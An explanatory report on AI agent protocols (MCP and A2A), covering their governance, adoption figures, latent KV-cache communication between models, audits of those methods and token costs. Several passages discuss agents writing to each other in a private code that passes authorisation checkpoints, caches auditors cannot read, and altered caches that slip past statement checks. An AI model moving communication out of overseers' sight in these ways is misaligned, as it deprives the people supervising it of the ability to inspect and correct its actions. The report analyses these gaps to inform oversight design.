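The paper responds that nobody had proposed a governance extension after more than six months. That could mean the problem is hard to solve, or that few companies ask groups of agents to vote. Either way, this weakens the paper's conclusion that governance needs a new layer above the protocols, at least for A2A. The case is stronger for MCP, where each agent would have to act as both client and server.

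A gateway could meet much of the audit requirement without changing the protocols. It would save each message with a fingerprint of the previous entry, a short code computed from that entry's contents. If someone later altered an entry, its fingerprint would no longer match the copy saved in the next entry. Kang and Diponegoro acknowledge that companies can build such systems themselves, but worry that each company would build a different one, leaving auditors without a common format.

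*Agentic Architecture of Information Systems* (Goujon, 2026) develops the idea of control outside the protocols, where a checkpoint lets an agent act only if the action has a verified authorisation. This guarantee depends on every route to an action having a working checkpoint, the keys being secure, and the system carrying out the same action it approved. The book is a conceptual proposal with no measured results. The guarantee covers only actions, so two agents could satisfy it while writing to each other in a private code.

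None of Kang and Diponegoro's six requirements would rule out such a code either. A company could ban unreadable messages at its own gateway, which may be stricter than the specification. The gateway could block binary files, unknown extensions and tools without an output schema. Ordinary text would be harder to check, because to tell "q7 vex" from a product code, the gateway would need a list of known codes or another model to judge whether a person could understand the message.

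## Who uses the protocols, and who governs them?

The specifications leave most of a message's content open, but a later version could add requirements, such as a clear title for every tool, or drop existing ones, such as the use of JSON. The effect of such a change depends on how many people use the protocols, and whether it happens depends on who can approve or block it.

### Downloads of MCP software

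The most common measure of MCP's growth is downloads of its official software development kits (SDKs), libraries of ready-made code for building clients and servers. Soria Parra, an Anthropic engineer and one of MCP's two inventors, gave a total of more than 97 million a month when the protocol was a year old (*MCP joins the Agentic AI Foundation*, 2025). Digital Applied (2026) took the April figure below from a conference speech he gave.

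| Date | Downloads a month | Reported by |
|---|---|---|
| 9 December 2025 | More than 97 million | Soria Parra |
| April 2026 | 110 million | Digital Applied |
| 28 July 2026 | More than 400 million | Anthropic |
| 28 July 2026 | Close to 500 million | Model Context Protocol |

Some writers give later dates for these numbers. AI Central, an online newsletter, dates the 97 million figure to early 2026. ITmedia, a Japanese technology publisher, reported nearly 500 million in September, but it gave the same milestones as the July announcement, so this probably wasn't a new count.

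Downloads grew by about 13% between December and April, then more than tripled by late July. New developers may account for some of that jump, but downloads don't measure the number of users. Automated software tests often start on an empty machine and download every library again. A team that runs such tests 200 times a day generates about 6,000 downloads a month, even if nobody uses its product. A popular package can also include the SDK, so people who install that package may download the SDK without ever using MCP.

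Download counts can also miss users, because a server built with one copy of the SDK can serve a million people, and a developer who writes a client from scratch doesn't need the SDK. According to the Model Context Protocol's deprecation policy, the project has no shared system for collecting usage data. It relies on reports from SDK maintainers to decide whether a feature has too few users to keep.

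### Tool calls

A tool call is better evidence of use because an agent has to act to produce one. According to the Agentic AI Foundation's *MCP Usage Surged as the Protocol Went Stateless* (2026), MCP calls from ChatGPT users reached 98 times their January level by August 2026. They more than doubled in August alone.

The foundation didn't publish the January total, so the 98-fold rise in calls by August could have been from 10,000 to 980,000 or from 10 million to 980 million. One request can also produce several calls. To help a user prepare for a meeting, ChatGPT might check a calendar, search Slack and email, and open files in Google Drive. If the average request led to one call in January and four in August, the number of requests rose 24.5-fold. OpenAI was also giving ChatGPT users more connected tools during this period, so the rise in calls partly reflects changes to one product.

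Other companies reported growth in different units. The email service Resend passed a million MCP calls in a month, and the software host Railway had more than six times as many daily MCP users in August as in July. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, said in the Model Context Protocol release announcement that agents make nearly 20% of the interactive queries on its service. This figure is more useful because it compares agents with people. But all of these companies appear in announcements that promote MCP, so they are unlikely to be typical.

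### A2A's supporters and its use on phones

The main adoption figure for A2A is the number of organizations that support it. Google launched the protocol with more than 50 supporters in April 2025, and the Linux Foundation (2025) counted more than 100 that June. The count passed 150 a year after launch, according to the Linux Foundation's *A2A Protocol Surpasses 150 Organizations, Lands in Major Cloud Platforms* (2026). It was still "over 150" in August 2026.

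A company that runs thousands of A2A agents counts once on this list, and so does one that has only endorsed the idea. The cloud providers Google, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services (AWS) all let customers run A2A agents, but that doesn't show whether customers do.

The Linux Foundation reported that Agent2Agent had more than 22,000 stars on GitHub, where developers use stars to bookmark code they like. The Agentic AI Foundation's *Agent2Agent (A2A)* page lists 6,198, down 70% on the previous year. The figures are consistent if the smaller one counts only stars added in the past year. A2A would then have gained about 20,700 the year before, for a total of nearly 27,000. That would mean interest from new developers fell sharply after the launch, though a company that already uses A2A has no reason to add a star.

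The clearest example of A2A in a consumer product is on phones. The Agentic AI Foundation's *A2A joins AAIF's open agentic stack* (2026) reports that Huawei made A2A the standard protocol between Celia, the assistant in its HarmonyOS operating system, and agents inside apps. Celia can give an app's agent a long job, ask it for recommendations or use it to operate the app's screens. Tencent's WeChat is connecting to Huawei's assistant and those of other phone makers in the same way, so users can ask an assistant to send a message or start a call.

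WeChat and Celia belong to different companies, so neither company can change the format of their messages on its own. The foundation doesn't say how many people use these features or how many messages the agents exchange.

Direct competitors also use MCP. In September 2026, OpenAI, Huawei and Alibaba each launched a platform for business agents that uses MCP to connect to tools, according to AI Central. Huawei's came with more than 5,000 general-purpose MCP "assets" and another 1,000 for particular industries. The three platforms run on different processors and models. Their shared use of MCP is better evidence of how widely it is used than the download count, although it doesn't show how much traffic each platform carries.

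### From company projects to a shared foundation

Google gave A2A to the Linux Foundation on 23 June 2025. The transfer covered the specification, the SDKs and the developer tools (Surapaneni, Segal and Vakoc, 2025, *Google Cloud donates A2A to Linux Foundation*). AWS, Cisco, Microsoft, Salesforce, SAP and ServiceNow joined Google as founding members of the new project. IBM's ACP merged into it two months later.

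The Linux Foundation set up the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) on 9 December 2025 with three projects. Anthropic contributed MCP, OpenAI contributed AGENTS.md, and the payments company Block contributed goose, an open-source program for running agents.

A2A moved into the AAIF in August 2026. This was a smaller change than MCP's transfer, because A2A already belonged to the Linux Foundation. Axios' *Google-backed agentic A2A protocol gets a new home* (2026) describes the change as a move from the foundation's wider portfolio to the part that specialises in agents. Mazin Gilbert, the AAIF's executive director, told Axios that companies want every layer of their agent software to be open, not just one protocol.

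The AAIF had ten projects by 22 October 2026, after four more donations. Deutscher (2026), in *Agentic AI Foundation adds four more open-source AI tools*, lists them:

| Project | Donor | Purpose |
|---|---|---|
| Open Responses | OpenAI | A common format for requests to language models |
| Agent Skills | Anthropic | A format for packages of instructions, examples and scripts |
| OpenEnv | Hugging Face | Connecting simulated training environments to different training systems |
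| OpenSandbox | Alibaba | Managing those environments |

### Members, fees and the board

The AAIF had fewer than 40 members at its launch and 305 by October 2026, the Agentic AI Foundation (2026) reports. Their rights depend on what they pay. The Agentic AI Foundation charges these fees to companies that already belong to the Linux Foundation:

| Tier | Fee | Representation |
|---|---|---|
| Platinum | $350,000 | A guaranteed seat on the governing board |
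| Gold | $200,000 | The right to nominate candidates for a shared, elected seat |
| Silver | $5,000 to $75,000, depending on number of employees | The right to nominate people to committees |
| Associate | Free for approved non-profits, universities and public bodies | No vote or board seat |

Eight American companies have held all eight Platinum places since the launch: AWS, Anthropic, Block, Bloomberg, Cloudflare, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. Huawei has built A2A into an operating system but is a Gold member, so it shares a seat with the rest of that tier. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology joined as an associate and has no vote.

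Nalley (2026), who works at AWS and chairs the foundation's board, explains how the foundation divides its work in *AAIF's First Quarter Success Story*. The board sets the overall strategy. A technical committee, with one person from each Platinum member, sets the requirements for new projects and reviews proposals. Anyone may watch its meetings. Seven working groups develop proposals on particular subjects. One covers "observability and traceability" and would be a natural place to discuss readable logs.

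These bodies decide which projects the AAIF accepts, but they don't write the protocols. Each project has its own rules for doing that, and MCP's differ considerably from A2A's.

### How someone changes MCP

The Model Context Protocol (2025) introduced Specification Enhancement Proposals (SEPs) for anyone who wants to change the specification. For example, a developer might write one to require a title for every MCP tool, so that a user asked to approve a call sees more than `q7_vex`. The proposal needs a sponsor from among the project's maintainers, the people responsible for its code and documents. The sponsor and other contributors then help the developer revise it.

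The Model Context Protocol's core maintainers steer the specification as a whole and meet every two weeks to discuss and vote on proposals. Two of them are lead maintainers, who can veto any of the group's decisions. Under the governance rules, their role is "Benevolent Dictator for Life", a common open-source term for someone with the final say.

mcp.directory's *MCP 2026-07-28* explains that an approved proposal to change the protocol can't become final until it is covered by the conformance suite, a set of automated tests that check whether software follows the specification. For the developer's proposal, a test could send a `tools/list` request and fail any server that returned a tool without a title. It would still pass a server that gave `q7_vex` the title "Q7 Vex", which doesn't explain what the tool does.

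The project uses the test suite to rate its SDKs. For example, the Model Context Protocol blog reports that the Ruby SDK reached Tier 1, the highest rating, after passing every test for two versions of the specification. The ratings give SDK developers a reason to follow the specification, but a company can still use MCP with software that has never been tested with the suite.

### The twelve-month rule

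MCP's maintainers must normally wait at least twelve months between deprecating a feature and removing it, counted from the release of the version that marks it as deprecated. On 28 July 2026, they deprecated sampling, which lets a server request text from the host's model. They would normally have to keep it in any version released before 28 July 2027.

The rule covers MCP's message formats as well as optional features like sampling. If the maintainers wanted to replace JSON with a binary encoding, they would first have to approve a proposal that explained how developers should switch. The new encoding would have to be in the specification by the time JSON was deprecated. Tier 1 SDKs would mark the affected code as deprecated, and developers would have at least a year to object or adapt.

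The Model Context Protocol's maintainers chose twelve months as a compromise. Companies with large MCP systems had called endless support for old versions "corrosive tech debt", while the maintainers didn't want to promise more than a year in such a fast-moving field. They can shorten the period to 90 days if a feature has a serious security flaw that they can't fix in place.

The twelve-month rule has gaps. If an SDK supports only the latest version of MCP, a developer who rarely updates could go straight from a version with a feature to one without it and never see a warning. The software company Zuplo points out that the July 2026 version, which introduced the rule, also removed sessions and the opening handshake outright. Before the rule existed, the project added a way to send several JSON-RPC messages in one batch in March 2025 and removed it that June.

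No feature has yet gone through the whole process, so the first test will probably come in mid-2027. Removing a feature from the specification doesn't stop existing software from working, and two companies that both support an older version can keep using it.

### Can one company control MCP or A2A?

In its August 2026 announcement, the Agentic AI Foundation (AAIF) presents neutral governance as protection against control by one company. It argues that direct competitors will support a protocol together only if none of them controls it, and says that A2A users no longer depend on a single vendor's product decisions.

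Under A2A's voting rules, Google cannot pass or block a change by itself. As of March 2026, the Agent2Agent steering committee had eight seats with one vote each, held by Google, Microsoft, Cisco, AWS, Salesforce, ServiceNow, SAP and IBM Research. A meeting needs at least four members, and a majority of those present decides, so three companies could pass a change at a small meeting. A change put to an electronic vote needs five votes to pass.

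These seats are an initial arrangement. The committee must choose a longer-term system to take effect 18 months after the project began in June 2025, which would be around December 2026, or at another time it sets. The new system could include others besides the eight companies, or give the most active contributors more weight. A2A has had 1,289 contributors from 262 organisations, but that total includes people who worked on code and documents, so it doesn't show who wrote the specification.

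MCP gives Anthropic, its original developer, more influence. Its rules reserve no seats for companies, and a maintainer who changes jobs keeps the role. But both lead maintainers, Soria Parra and Den Delimarsky, work at Anthropic (Model Context Protocol, 2026). So do at least two of the other six core maintainers, Peter Alexander, who wrote the proposal to remove sessions, and Paul Carleton. The Model Context Protocol's *January MCP Core Maintainer Update* gives Alexander's employer, and Nalley identifies Carleton as an Anthropic engineer. Of the others, Clare Liguori works at AWS and Nick Cooper at OpenAI.

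Anthropic's staff can therefore block a change more easily than they can force one through. The lead maintainers could veto replacing JSON even if every other core maintainer wanted it. Anthropic's staff could not replace it on their own, because their four votes out of eight are not a majority. Amending the governance rules requires the votes of two-thirds of the core maintainers, or six out of eight, and the approval of LF Projects, the Linux Foundation company that holds the project. But only a lead maintainer can propose an amendment.

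The lead maintainers of the Model Context Protocol also have power over who votes, because they can appoint core maintainers directly and remove them. In principle, they could replace colleagues who disagreed with them, since the rules don't prevent it. That would be hard to hide, because they are expected under the rules to explain their decisions publicly, and it could drive other companies away from the protocol.

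The record so far doesn't suggest that Anthropic uses this power to keep others out. AWS contributed Tasks, the extension for long-running work. Anthropic and OpenAI developed MCP Apps together, using earlier work by OpenAI and a community project. Nalley says the move to neutral governance made their collaboration possible. But MCP Apps launched only 48 days after the AAIF, so the two companies had probably started working on it before the move. Alexander's proposal to remove sessions came from Anthropic, but the project describes a stateless design as one of the changes developers requested most.

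The AAIF's claim is therefore stronger for A2A than for MCP. Anthropic gave up ownership of MCP, but its employees still have the final say over the specification. This matters for readable messages because this small group could stop MCP from dropping JSON, but could also reject a rule that made messages easier for people to understand.

AI Central argues that Anthropic and Google gave up any say over how others use their protocols when they made them free to adopt. Huawei can run thousands of MCP tools on its own chips without Anthropic's permission. MCP's Apache 2.0 licence also lets anyone copy and change the specification, so a company overruled by the lead maintainers could publish its own version. It would have to persuade its partners to use that version too.

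### What happened to rival efforts

AGNTCY began as a possible rival to A2A and became a partner. Cisco created it to help agents find and communicate with each other, and later contributed it to the Linux Foundation. When A2A joined the foundation in June 2025, Cisco announced it was adding A2A support to AGNTCY's directory, identity, messaging and monitoring software. AGNTCY now provides services for A2A messages, such as the encrypted SLIM binding. Cisco also has a seat on A2A's steering committee.

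The status of the Agent Network Protocol (ANP) is less clear. ANP is an independent open-source project that aims to let agents find and verify each other across the internet without a central registry. The Linux Foundation's A2A announcements of June 2025 and April 2026 mention AGNTCY but not ANP, and nothing in them indicates that ANP merged into A2A the way IBM's protocol did.

In the Linux Foundation announcement of April 2026, Luca Muscariello, an engineer who represents Cisco on the A2A committee, calls A2A the "syntactic layer" for communication between agents and sees room for "richer semantics" on top of it. AGNTCY's developers may yet compete with others over that semantic layer, which would define more of what messages mean as well as their form.

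## Could agents exchange internal states instead of text?

MCP and A2A both carry messages that an agent has already put into words or structured data. Language models can skip that step through latent communication, in which software copies the numbers that one model computes internally and loads them into another model. This works well between copies of one open model on hardware that a single team controls, but it would be much harder between separate companies.

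### Hidden states and the KV cache

A language model first turns each token into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents it. The list then passes through a stack of layers, and each layer outputs a new list called a hidden state. Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, has 36 layers, and each of its hidden states contains 4,096 numbers.

The last hidden state determines the probability of every possible next token. If the model gives "Tuesday" 60% and "Wednesday" 40%, the software picks one word and discards the rest. *Beyond Tokens* (Liu, 2026), a survey of latent communication, estimates that one token conveys at most 15 to 17 bits, while a hidden state can hold more than 40,000. But the larger figure is raw storage capacity, and much of what a hidden state holds may be irrelevant to the agent that receives it.

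Layers combine information from different tokens through attention. In every layer, the model computes a key and a value for each token and stores both in the KV cache. For a new token it also computes a query, compares the query with all the stored keys, and averages the values, giving more weight to those whose keys match best:

```text
weight of token i = exp(q·kᵢ / √d) / sum of the same expression over all tokens
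output            = sum of (weight of token i × vᵢ)
```

Here *q* is the query, *kᵢ* and *vᵢ* are the key and value of token *i*, and *d* is the length of a key. If two earlier tokens score 2 and 0 after division by √*d*, their weights are 0.88 and 0.12.

The cache saves the model from recomputing every key and value each time it adds a token. It also lets a second copy of the model continue where the first stopped, because later tokens depend on the earlier text only through these stored keys and values.

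### A relay step by step

Suppose the hardware shop runs two agents on Qwen3-8B. A stock agent has a 300-token record of recent sales, and an ordering agent has a 50-token prompt that asks how many bulbs to buy. With LatentMAS, a system that Zou, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Latent Collaboration in Multi-Agent Systems*, introduced, the exchange would go like this:

1. The stock agent processes its 300 tokens, and each of the 36 layers stores 300 keys and 300 values.
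2. The agent continues for 40 steps without producing words. In each step, the software takes the last hidden state, multiplies it by a fixed matrix so that it resembles an embedding, and feeds it back in as the next input. Each layer of the cache now has 340 positions.
3. The software copies the keys and values from all 36 layers.
4. In every layer, it places them before the ordering agent's own keys and values.
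5. The ordering agent writes its answer. Its queries match against all 390 positions, so it can use the sales record without receiving the text.

```text
For each layer:
keys   = [340 from stock agent] [50 from ordering agent]
values = [340 from stock agent] [50 from ordering agent]
```

The software must number the joined cache as one sequence, because Qwen3 and many other models encode a token's position by rotating its key. *Agent Primitives* (Jin, Kuang and colleagues, 2026) instead places the sender's cache after the receiver's instructions. In this example, its method would rotate each of the stock agent's keys by 50 more positions, so the stock agent's first entry would become number 51.

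A log of the exchange would contain millions of numbers. The first 300 positions correspond to tokens in the sales record, but the 40 latent steps were never expressed in words. LatentMAS has a "debug mode" that converts such steps into text, but an auditor who relied on it would need evidence that the text preserved whatever influenced the ordering agent.

### What the main methods send

Liu's survey compares 18 methods. Five of them illustrate the main choices:

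| Method | What it sends | Must the two models match? |
|---|---|---|
| CIPHER | Weighted averages of token embeddings | They must share a table of embeddings |
| Interlat | Hidden states from the last layer, which it can compress | They need similar designs, and the receiver needs a trained adapter |
| Cache-to-Cache | The KV cache, converted by a trained network | No, but each pair needs its own network |
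| KVComm | The KV cache from selected layers | Yes, or they must be compatible versions |
| LatentMAS | The KV cache from all layers, including latent steps | Yes |

CIPHER is the closest to ordinary text. In the example above, it would send an embedding that is 60% "Tuesday" and 40% "Wednesday", so the receiver would also get the sender's uncertainty.

*Cache-to-Cache* (Fu, Min and colleagues, 2025) describes a different method from the relay. Both models process the same question, then a trained network converts the first model's cache and adds the result to the second model's cache, position by position. This changes the contents of the second model's cache without making it longer.

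### The size of a message

In each layer, Qwen3-8B stores eight sets of keys and values per token, with 128 numbers in each key and each value. In a common 16-bit format, every number takes two bytes:

```text
2 (key and value) × 36 layers × 8 sets × 128 numbers × 2 bytes = 147,456 bytes per token
```

That is 144 KiB, the figure that Rossi, Raghunath and colleagues (2026), in *Receiver-Conditioned Latent Communication Gives 94% CacheBack*, give for this model. English text averages about four characters per token, so 1,000 tokens compare as follows:

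| Form of 1,000 tokens | Size | Time over a 300 Mbit/s Wi-Fi link |
|---|---|---|
| Text | 4 KB | 0.0001 seconds |
| KV cache from one layer | 4.1 MB | 0.1 seconds |
| Hidden states from the last layer | 8.2 MB | 0.2 seconds |
| KV cache from all 36 layers | 147 MB | 3.9 seconds |

The full cache is about 37,000 times as large as the text. In practice the gap can be wider, because a text message is usually a summary, while the cache covers everything the sender has processed. Rossi and colleagues had three agents read different Wikipedia articles, at least 40,000 tokens each, and report to a fourth. The full caches would total about 17.7 GB and take nearly eight minutes to send over that Wi-Fi link.

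They would also take up 120,000 positions in the receiver's context window. On every task, this left Qwen3-8B too little room for an answer, which defeats one purpose of dividing the reading among several agents.

Inside a data centre, transfer time matters much less. The connection between chips in Rossi and colleagues' server carries 450 GB per second, so sending 147 MB takes a third of a millisecond. Text, by contrast, has to be generated one token at a time, and preparing the three text reports took a median of 73 seconds.

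Researchers have found several ways to send less data. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) send the cache from a single layer, which reduces the volume by a factor of 28 to 36 (*Task-Oriented Key-Layer KV Communication for Efficient Latent Multi-Agent Collaboration*). In CacheBack, by Rossi and colleagues, the receiver first sends its question, and the sender returns only the positions that its attention weights mark as relevant.

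For positions that come from the source text, CacheBack can also send token IDs, which are the tokens' numbers in the model's vocabulary, and let the receiver recompute the rest. This makes a message about 75 times smaller than the same selection sent as lists of 4,096 numbers, and cuts the Wi-Fi transfer from 664 to 9 milliseconds. Anyone with the vocabulary can turn token IDs back into words, so the version best suited to slow connections can also be mostly decoded. Rossi and colleagues sent the lists in their experiments because the difference hardly mattered on their fast hardware.

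### The gains that researchers claim

Zou and colleagues compared LatentMAS with agents that exchanged text on nine benchmarks. LatentMAS was 2.8 percentage points more accurate on average when the agents worked in sequence, and 4.6 points when several specialists reported to a summarizer. It was also at least four times as fast and generated 71% to 84% fewer tokens. The difference in accuracy varied by test. With the small Qwen3-4B model, the agents that exchanged text scored 1.6 points higher on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems. With Qwen3-14B, LatentMAS scored 5.4 points higher on a programming test.

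Fu and colleagues report that Cache-to-Cache was about 3% to 5% more accurate than text and 2.5 times as fast on average. With one pair of very small models, a question took 1,596 milliseconds using text and 445 using the cache. Text was slower mainly because the first model spent 1,312 milliseconds writing its 80-token message.

Jin and colleagues also found that irrelevant material did less harm when a model received a cache instead of text. They had one copy of Qwen3-8B start solving each maths problem and a second copy continue the solution, after adding three sentences from unrelated problems. The second copy solved 73% of the problems when it received the first copy's work as text and 100% when it received the cache.

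The speed gains come from the sender not having to write anything. The accuracy gains are harder to explain. They might come from useful information in the cache, from the extra computation, or from a general change in the receiver's behaviour when its cache contains more entries. Zhang, Li and colleagues' single-layer method was up to 23.3 points more accurate than sending every layer, so sending more information doesn't necessarily produce better answers.

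### The August 2026 audit

Cheng, Das and Ramnath (2026), in *When Does Latent Communication Pay?*, tested whether the receiver uses what is in the cache. They kept the receiver and its prompt the same and replaced only the cache:

| Cache | Contents |
|---|---|
| Matching | The sender's real cache for the current question |
| Mismatched | The sender's real cache for a different question |
| Irrelevant | A cache from facts in the same format that can't answer the question |
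| Zeroed | Zeros in every position |
| Random | Random numbers with the same average and spread as the real cache |

If the content of the cache matters, a matching cache should give better results than a mismatched one. Comparing the matching cache only with a cache of zeros would not be enough to show this, because a model may work poorly with a blank cache for other reasons.

In the first set of tests, the receiver needed facts that only the sender had. The sender saw four statements in the form "invyqqz keeps signal word zevrlel". The software invented the words for each question, so no model could have learned them in training. The receiver saw one of the signal words and had to choose which of the four names went with it. These are the results for LatentMAS with Qwen3-8B, in three runs of 500 questions:

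| Cache | Correct answers in each run | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Matching | 500, 500, 500 | 100% |
| Irrelevant | 126, 122, 117 | 23–25% |
| Mismatched | 53, 60, 53 | 11–12% |
| Zeroed | 8, 11, 8 | About 2% |

Guessing would give 25%, but scores can fall below that because answers the software couldn't parse counted as wrong. The mismatched cache also misled the receiver, which chose the answer that fitted the wrong set of facts about 64% of the time.

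Three other models, Qwen3-4B, Qwen3-14B and Microsoft's phi-4, also scored above 99% with the matching cache. Mistral-Nemo-12B scored 84% to 86%. When Cheng and colleagues rewrote the facts as short paragraphs, Qwen3-8B again answered every question correctly.

Qwen3-8B also scored 100% when the facts appeared as text in its prompt, so text was enough to convey these particular facts. This wasn't a direct comparison of text and cache, though, because the sender didn't have to decide what to write.

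The second set of tests used the standard benchmarks GSM8K (maths problems), ARC-Challenge (science questions) and MedQA (medical exam questions). In these tests, the receiver could see the whole question and often solve it alone. Cheng and colleagues ran each test five times with 500 questions.

| Model | Test | Matching cache | Mismatched cache | Difference in points | Within 2.8 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
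| Qwen3-4B | GSM8K | 90.76% | 89.24% | +1.52 | Yes |
| Qwen3-4B | ARC-Challenge | 88.28% | 88.08% | +0.20 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B | GSM8K | 93.68% | 93.68% | 0.00 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B | ARC-Challenge | 96.60% | 96.96% | −0.36 | Yes |
| Qwen3-8B | MedQA | 75.20% | 74.80% | +0.40 | Yes |
| Qwen3-14B | GSM8K | 93.56% | 94.00% | −0.44 | Yes |
| Qwen3-14B | ARC-Challenge | 96.40% | 96.44% | −0.04 | Yes |
| Mistral-Nemo-12B | GSM8K | 79.20% | 80.32% | −1.12 | Not established |
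| Mistral-Nemo-12B | ARC-Challenge | 13.44% | 14.32% | −0.88 | Not established |

The last column reports an equivalence test, which checks whether the results rule out a true difference larger than a chosen limit. The limit was 2.8 points, the average gain Zou and colleagues claimed for agents working in sequence. All seven Qwen3 results passed. The Mistral-Nemo differences were also small, but too uncertain to pass once the researchers corrected for running several tests.

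On these benchmarks, the receiver did about as well with the cache from the wrong question as with the cache from the right one. Random caches reduced accuracy to 2% or less, so the models weren't ignoring what they received. On MedQA, a zeroed cache lowered Qwen3-8B's accuracy by 14.7 points, while a cache from the wrong question lowered it by 0.4. If the real cache had been compared only with a zeroed one, the whole 14.7 points might have been attributed to the sender's reasoning about the question.

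The relay could even do harm. With Qwen3-4B on ARC-Challenge, the zeroed cache averaged 95.8%, about 7.5 points more than the matching one.

The benchmark results may not generalise far. The GSM8K and ARC-Challenge questions came from the public training sets, so the models may have memorised some answers and needed less help. Cheng and colleagues repeated the Qwen3-8B maths test with official test questions and again found no advantage for the matching cache. Most scores were also so high that even a useful message could have raised them only a little.

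Harder problems may leave more room for useful messages. In *Do Latent Channels Actually Communicate?*, Zhang and Emu (2026) found that LatentMAS raised Qwen3-4B's score on MATH-500, a set of harder maths problems, by 15 points. A message from a different problem still gave 8.33 of those points, and the other 6.67 depended on having the right message. On GSM8K, the right message raised Qwen3-4B's score by 5.17 points compared with a message from a different problem, but lowered Qwen3-8B's by 2.29. These estimates came from only 100 questions for Qwen3-4B and 60 for Qwen3-8B, and the drop could easily be due to chance.

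### Three systems, three results

Cheng and colleagues also gave the private-facts test to KVComm and Cache-to-Cache:

| System | Matching | Mismatched | Zeroed | Transfer of private facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LatentMAS | 100% | 11–12% | About 2% | Complete |
| KVComm | 31–33% | 22–23% | 24–25% | Partial |
| Cache-to-Cache | 23% | 21–25% | 5–7% | None detected |

KVComm sent the cache from 11 of the model's 36 layers. The researchers chose those layers using practice questions of the same kind as the test questions, so the system might do worse on an unfamiliar task. For Cache-to-Cache, they used the released network that converts caches from Qwen2.5-7B to Qwen3-8B.

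Fu and colleagues trained the Cache-to-Cache network with both models reading the same input, whereas the audit gave the facts to only one model. Cache-to-Cache could therefore improve a receiver's understanding of a shared question and still fail this test. The audit also covered only one released version of each system.

*When Latent Agents Lie* (Brito and Baquero, 2026) also suggests that caches help when agents have different information. Brito and Baquero divided the evidence for 65 questions among several agents running Qwen3-4B. The final agent gave the exact answer to 34% of the questions with caches and 23% with text, but the sample was too small for much confidence in that difference. The caches took up about 279 MB per question.

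### Why separate companies would find it hard

The shop's agent, StoreBuyer, and the wholesaler's agent, BrightSupply, each have facts that the other lacks. The audit suggests that a cache would be most useful in this situation, but the two companies would have to overcome several obstacles to use one.

To exchange internal states, agents would need matching checkpoints, meaning the same saved version of the same model. With A2A, BrightSupply can replace its model without telling its customers. If it exchanged caches instead, an upgrade could break its connection with every customer still using the old version. A company with 50 suppliers would need a compatible model for each of them.

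Both sides would also need access to their models' internal states. According to Liu, the release of open models such as Llama and Qwen helped make latent communication practical. A company that rents a closed model over the internet normally receives only its output. The model's provider could pass caches between two customers on its own machines, but both customers would have to trust it to do so.

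Caches are also much larger than text. A2A doesn't forbid sending a cache as raw bytes, but its JSON form would encode them in Base64, increasing the 147 MB for 1,000 tokens to about 197 MB. The text itself takes 4 KB. Two companies could send a cache this large occasionally, but doing so for every message would be hard to justify.

Finally, a cache may reveal more than its sender intends. If StoreBuyer's prompt included the highest price the shop would pay, its full cache would contain keys and values computed from that figure. Brito and Baquero cite several studies in which researchers recovered private information from models' internal states. The shop could check a text message for the price before sending it, but it has no equally simple way to check a cache.

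Liu recommends latent communication for closely connected agents that share a model and need fast replies, when nobody has to see the messages. He recommends text for work between organisations or work that people must supervise.

### How much do translators help?

Translators such as Cache-to-Cache remove the need for identical models. Fu and colleagues connected models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families, including models of different sizes. They trained only the network between the two models, using 500,000 examples from a general dataset.

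That training still requires access to both models, because the software feeds the converted cache into the receiver and uses errors in the receiver's answers to adjust the network. Each direction between two models also needs a separate translator. Ten models would need 90 translators (10 × 9), and an eleventh model would require 20 more. *KV Cache Translation across Heterogeneous Large Language Models* (2026) identifies this growth as a weakness of Cache-to-Cache and proposes a mixture of translators instead.

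Another approach is to convert every cache to and from one shared format. Ten models would then need only 20 translators, much as MCP reduces the number of connectors between applications and services. But somebody would have to define the format and persuade developers to support it, and each new model would probably need its own translators.

Newer work has made differences between models less of an obstacle. *Dual-Cache Latent Space Communication between Heterogeneous Language Models* (2026) presents a translator for models that divide text into tokens differently. *Vision Wormhole* (2026) describes another translator, some tests of which used receivers that got the source information only through the cache. Cheng and colleagues detected no transfer in that situation with Cache-to-Cache, the only translator they audited. Testing the newer systems with mismatched caches would show whether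 they do better.

Two cooperating companies that run open models could therefore exchange caches without choosing the same model. But translators don't help a company whose model is closed, and they don't let either side inspect what it sends or receives.

### Caches that someone has altered

Brito and Baquero examined a system in which each agent sends a short readable statement along with its cache. A program that checked the statements missed changes to the caches, because an attacker could alter a cache without changing the statement sent with it. Checking the caches for unusual numbers caught crude changes but missed more careful ones.

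Signing worked better. The sender's software used HMAC, which can also protect MCP's `requestState`, to sign the cache, the statement and the agent's identity. The receiver accepted all 774 unaltered caches and rejected all 295 altered ones. However, checking a signature only detects changes made after signing, so a harmful cache can have a valid signature if the sender is dishonest or controlled by an attacker. Signed text has the same weakness, but a person can read it and question its claims.

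*KVMARK* (Beheshti and Xu, 2026) puts a hidden mark in the cache itself. In the paper's own tests, the method verified all 1,500 transfers between agents and raised no false alarms. It relies on one operator that has full access to every agent and holds the master key. A company could use it to protect its own agents, but the shop and the wholesaler would first have to agree on who would run it for both.

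## Does the cost of text push agents toward compact or private formats?

Companies whose agents can't exchange internal states will keep sending text, but they may look for cheaper kinds, which could be harder to read. So far, the cost has mostly led developers to keep text out of the model's context, and people can still read most of what agents send. Agents have invented a private shorthand in laboratory tests, but under stronger pressure than ordinary token costs create.

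### Where the tokens go

Companies that sell access to language models usually charge for each token a model reads or writes. In an MCP application, tool descriptions make up much of what the model reads, because most clients load all of them before the user asks for anything. Anthropic's *Introducing advanced tool use on the Claude Developer Platform* (2025) gives an example with five servers, including GitHub and Slack. The descriptions of their 58 tools take up about 55,000 tokens, more than a quarter of a 200,000-token context window.

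Suppose the model costs $3 per million tokens it reads, and the agent needs ten steps to finish a task. The model receives the descriptions again at every step:

```text
58 tools × 950 tokens        = 55,100 tokens
55,100 × $3 / 1,000,000      = $0.165 per step
$0.165 × 10 steps            = $1.65 per task
```

At 1,000 tasks a day, the company would spend $1,650 a day on tool descriptions, even if each task used only two of the tools. Caching can reduce this from $1.65 to about $0.31 per task if the provider stores its work on the repeated text and charges a tenth of the price to reuse it. The descriptions still take up the same space in the context window.

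Intermediate results are the other large source of token use. In an example from Anthropic's *Code execution with MCP*, a user asks an agent to download a meeting transcript and attach it to a customer's record. The model doesn't need to read the transcript to do this, but it receives the text as the result of one tool call and writes it out again as an argument of the next. For a two-hour meeting, this could add 50,000 tokens, and the model may make mistakes as it copies.

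A shorthand between agents would do little to reduce either cost, because the descriptions come from the tools' developers and the transcript comes from a file. The obvious remedy is to give the model less of both.

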